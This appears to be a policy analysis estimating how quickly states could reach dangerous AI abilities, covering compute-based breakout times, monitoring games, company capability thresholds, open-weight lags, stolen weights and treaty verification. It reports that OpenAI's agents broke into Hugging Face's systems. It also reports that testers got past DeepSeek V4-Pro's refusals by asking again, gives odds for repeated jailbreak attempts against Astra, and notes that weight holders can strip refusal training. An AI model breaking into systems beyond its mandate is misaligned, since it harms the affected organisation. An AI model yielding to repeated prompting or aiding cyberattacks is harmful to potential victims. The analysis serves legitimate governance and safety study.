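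In the full model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would go faster the later it started. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, even though neither country's AI has improved. A monitoring system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The same comparison of breakout time with detection time applies to Iran, but here breakout time shrinks even while both countries comply.

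Gan adds a game in which each country pays for monitoring and weighs the gains from cheating. Detections occur at random, so the mathematics is the same as for random inspections of a centrifuge plant. With Gan's illustrative values, a chance of about 32 percent of catching a cheater within the 12 months is enough to make cheating unprofitable, so any attempt that did occur would succeed about two times in three. Both countries find the agreement worth its cost until month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8.

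Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates, and has no evidence for the value that each country places on winning. Gan's figures in months are therefore less useful than the mechanism, which depends mainly on chip stocks continuing to grow. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, with a five-year pause from 2035. With Gan's values, an agreement would fail long before such a pause ended unless monitoring became much cheaper or faster, or the two countries also stopped adding chips.

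## What a compute-based estimate for AI would miss

A compute estimate gives how long a state would need to repeat one training run. The run in the worked example, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was an arbitrary end point. A better end point would be a level of AI ability that governments agree is dangerous, but they have not agreed on one. The nearest substitutes are the thresholds that AI companies set for their own models.

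### Company thresholds as end points

The table shows three thresholds that companies used in 2026. OpenAI's definition comes from its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's definitions come from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to the policy's wording.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Which models meet it | What it would add to a state's abilities |
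|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on a larger scale than its own hackers could manage |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 as meeting it | Little, if it already has trained chemists and biologists |
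| Anthropic, CB-2 | Do the work of world-leading specialists in developing a new chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not | Expertise that it may lack |

CB-1 is a sensible warning sign for terrorism but a poor end point for a state, which can usually hire people with far more than an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 would suit a state better, but it is harder to test.

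Deciding whether a model meets a threshold takes judgment, whereas two inspectors who weigh the same uranium and measure its enrichment should get the same result. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on September 1 it decided that it was. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the flaws in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI based its decision on all this evidence.

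Anthropic's findings on CB-2 are less certain. It judged that Mythos 5, an earlier model, did not meet the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. Anthropic has also changed its description of CB-2, from helping moderately resourced teams with expert support to replacing world-leading specialists. It calls this a clarification, but if the new wording is stricter, any estimate of the time to CB-2 would lengthen even if no country's AI had changed.

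An analyst could measure a state against a threshold by asking whether any organization in the country has a model that meets it. The answer is only a yes or no, and outsiders can't get it unless the developer publishes its test results, which a secret government project would not do. An estimate in months would also require the training compute of a model that meets the threshold, which analysts usually don't know. For example, a May 2026 table by Epoch AI has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading models of that year.

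### When the model already exists

Breakout time assumes that a state has to make its own fissile material. But a state that wants the abilities of an existing AI model may not have to train anything. On September 3, two days after announcing the Critical rating, OpenAI began to release Astra widely with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). For a state without such a model, the time to the same ability is the shortest of several routes:

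time = min(training time, wait for an open-weight model, time to gain access to an existing model)

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on private machines, where its developer can't monitor it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access to the model on the developer's computers.

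Unlike other governments, the American government has jurisdiction over OpenAI. OpenAI ran some tests of Astra without its cyber safeguards, so a less restricted version already existed. How quickly the government could obtain that version depends on law and politics, not on how many chips the country has. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI laboratories have become powerful actors whose decisions about releasing models can directly affect risk.

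A foreign user with ordinary access has to get past the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59 percent of the time. This calculation makes the whole system look weaker than it is, because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts, and someone who keeps trying is easier to notice.

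### The lag of open-weight models

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. They find the newest closed model that an open-weight model matches, then count the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the other estimates are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

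| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI tested each model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated networks. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

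If the lag were also four to seven months for Astra, an open-weight model would match it between early January and early April 2027. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not manage the hardest levels of ExploitBench. The lag may therefore be longest for the abilities that make a model Critical.

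Open-weight models can already do some dangerous work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is.

The safeguards on these models do little to slow a user down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past its refusals by asking again, and Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection. The models are also cheap to run. An attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

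The lag between the best AI models and open-weight ones is the same everywhere, so it can't be used to rank countries. Anyone in Japan or Algeria can download an open-weight model on the day of its release. Chips still limit how many copies a state can run at once, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

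AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities. The value of that time depends on how fast the defenders work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

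### Stolen weights

A state could also steal the weights of a closed model, much as it could acquire stolen highly enriched uranium metal and skip the longest steps of a bomb project. Inspectors can notice that uranium is missing, but copying the weights leaves the original file in place. Counting the state's chips would not reveal the theft either, because it would have no more of them than before.

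Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions that OpenAI keeps Astra under stricter isolation and encrypts its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. An outside analyst can put a range on the open-weight lag, but has little basis for estimating how long a capable intelligence service would need to defeat these measures.

### Staff, failed runs and data

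If a state does have to train its own model, the compute for the final run may be a poor guide to how long that will take. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of general ability. The last column applies the compute formula to a state with 100,000 chips at 40 percent utilization.

| Model | Release | Training compute, in FLOP | Score | Time to repeat the run |
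|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 | 145 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | 19 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | 29 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 40 hours |

The four newer models have similar scores with overlapping margins of error, but Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. An analyst who took Grok 4 as the standard for this level of ability would estimate a breakout time of almost five months, while one who took Kimi K2.5 would estimate less than two days.

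Algorithmic progress can't explain the whole difference. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4, and an 86-fold improvement in that time would be far faster than the highest published rates. GPT-5 came out one month after Grok 4 and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI may have overestimated Grok 4's compute, but the developers also differed in their methods, data and staff. Kimi's developer could learn from what others had published in the meantime.

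A state with 100,000 chips and no experience could not produce a model like Kimi K2.5 in 40 hours. Its engineers would first have to choose a design, collect and clean the data, and run many smaller experiments, some of which would fail. If this work took three times as much compute as the final run, the 145 days in the worked example would become 580, or about 19 months. A team that had trained a similar model before could skip much of this work. India's third reprocessing plant, which it finished far faster than its second, shows how much such experience can matter.

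Extra chips may also help less than the compute formula implies. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. Some shortfall is likely because researchers need time to interpret one experiment before they plan the next.

The need for data has grown as well. Epoch AI found that training data per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) had grown about threefold a year in open-weight models since 2022. A state could download some of this data, but it may have to make or buy the rest.

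### National AI rankings

Some published rankings are meant to include talent and data. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the Tortoise Global AI Index combine indicators such as research papers, investment, skilled workers, computing infrastructure and government policy into a weighted score for each country. They are designed to compare national AI sectors, not to measure how soon a country could train a dangerous model.

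Using them for that purpose would repeat mistakes from the industrial indices of nuclear capacity. In a weighted sum, a country can make up for missing chips with good policies and many papers. Suppose one country scores 10 for compute, 80 for talent and 90 for policy, and another scores 90, 60 and 20. With equal weights, the first country ranks higher, 60 to 57, even though it could not train a large model. Users of Stanford's tool can change the weights and so at least check how much a ranking depends on them.

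Talent is also hard to count. Papers and job profiles are available for many countries, as steel output was for Meyer, but they are only proxies for what matters here, the number of people who have run very large training jobs and would do so for the government. Such people may number in the hundreds, and a national total of AI workers would hardly change if they all moved abroad.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have studied the narrower question of which countries host AI chips in public cloud data centers and whose companies own them. Like Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of enrichment and reprocessing plants, their survey records the equipment itself. But it does not cover private sites such as xAI's Colossus, which would be essential for estimating how large a training run a country could do.

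### Telling civilian training from prohibited training

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what their owners were training. The political scientists Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman studied how two features of 24 military technologies affected arms control: how easily outsiders could distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy used the technology. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because inspectors can learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

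Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, so inspectors need close access. But because nuclear technology has few uses, that access reveals little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. During the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials feared that inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry, but did not raise any wider danger to their security.

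Biotechnology combines both problems. As War on the Rocks explains, a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system, though political disputes are also part of the reason. Volpe and Vaynman found almost no agreements covering technologies with both problems, and they expect AI to be one of them.

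For large training runs, an inspector would probably have to test the finished models to tell a chatbot from a model for cyberattacks, because both can come from the same chips and use the same power. Inspecting data centers also poses a serious problem because many of them hold the data of thousands of customers.

A limit on the size of training runs would avoid having to judge their purpose, but it would have to be very low, because a higher limit would allow runs that are hard to detect. For example, 3,700 chips at 40 percent utilization could repeat the Kimi K2.5 run in about six weeks, and that many chips would fit in an ordinary data center. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP, would have forbidden every model in the table above, including GPT-4.

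Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had put its missiles in silos, which looked nothing like a space center, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. The AI Futures Project's plan is meant to create a similar difference by agreement. As Gan describes it, training would be allowed only in declared, audited clusters, so a large run anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

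### Whether compute can anchor a warning time

Supporters of compute limits argue that chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, since large clusters are hard to hide. In Gan's model, the follower's 12-month catch-up time falls to 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. If this is right, a government could learn a good deal from a rival's chip count about how quickly it has to respond.

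*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The state would have to remove its large chip clusters under supervision during that time, whereas a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its centrifuges still running. The draft's notes also suggest putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

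The opposing view is that AI is too general a technology for this kind of control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and governments can cap. The institute describes AI as an industrial competition over compute, chip factories and talent. It also suspects that China wants to slow other countries down while China catches up.

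This objection is stronger against a treaty than against measurement. If AI is a competition over industrial inputs, counting them is useful, and compute is one of the inputs the institute lists. But a count of chips, factories and staff would measure something closer to a state's long-term self-sufficiency than to how soon a particular danger could arise.

Finke, who supports an agreement, also concedes that a limit on training compute would not stop AI from improving, because better data and algorithms would still help. Gan's calculation includes the money and staff that monitoring requires but not the risk that inspectors might learn secrets. Volpe and Vaynman's evidence suggests that governments often find that risk the larger obstacle.

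Analysts can estimate fairly reliably from a chip count how soon a state could finish a training run of a given size. To estimate how soon the state would become dangerous, they would also need to know how much compute the dangerous ability takes and that the state can't download or steal a model that has it, and they know neither for cyberattacks.

### Measures that could be defined now

Some narrower measures are possible with data that already exist or that companies could publish.

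| Measure | Unit | Available data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to repeat a named training run | Days, for a stated share of a country's chips | National chip estimates, compute estimates for some models | Experience, data and earlier experiments |
| Open-weight lag for one ability | Months | AISI's and Epoch AI's tests | The same for every country |
| Time to build a large data center | Months | Construction records | Existing and small sites |
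| Time to get past a model's safeguards | Hours of expert work | Developers' own tests | Depends on the testers' skill |
| Models above a stated threshold | Yes or no | Company announcements | Secret models |

A tenth of the chips that ChinaTalk estimated were in China in spring 2026 could repeat a training run the size of GPT-5's in about 11 days at 40 percent utilization. Uncertainty in the number of chips alone gives a range of 6 to 17 days. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5's training compute is speculative, and the estimate covers only the final run by a team that already has the data and method.

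The time needed to get past safeguards may be the easiest to add, since AI companies already pay testers to try. If they recorded how many hours the testers needed, a government could tell whether a new model's safeguards would delay an attacker by an afternoon or by months. The result would apply only to access through the company's systems, because people who have the weights can often remove a model's training to refuse.

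Public evidence does not yet support any estimate in months for biological weapons. Developers can say whether a model meets the CB-1 or CB-2 threshold, but no published figure links either threshold to an amount of compute.
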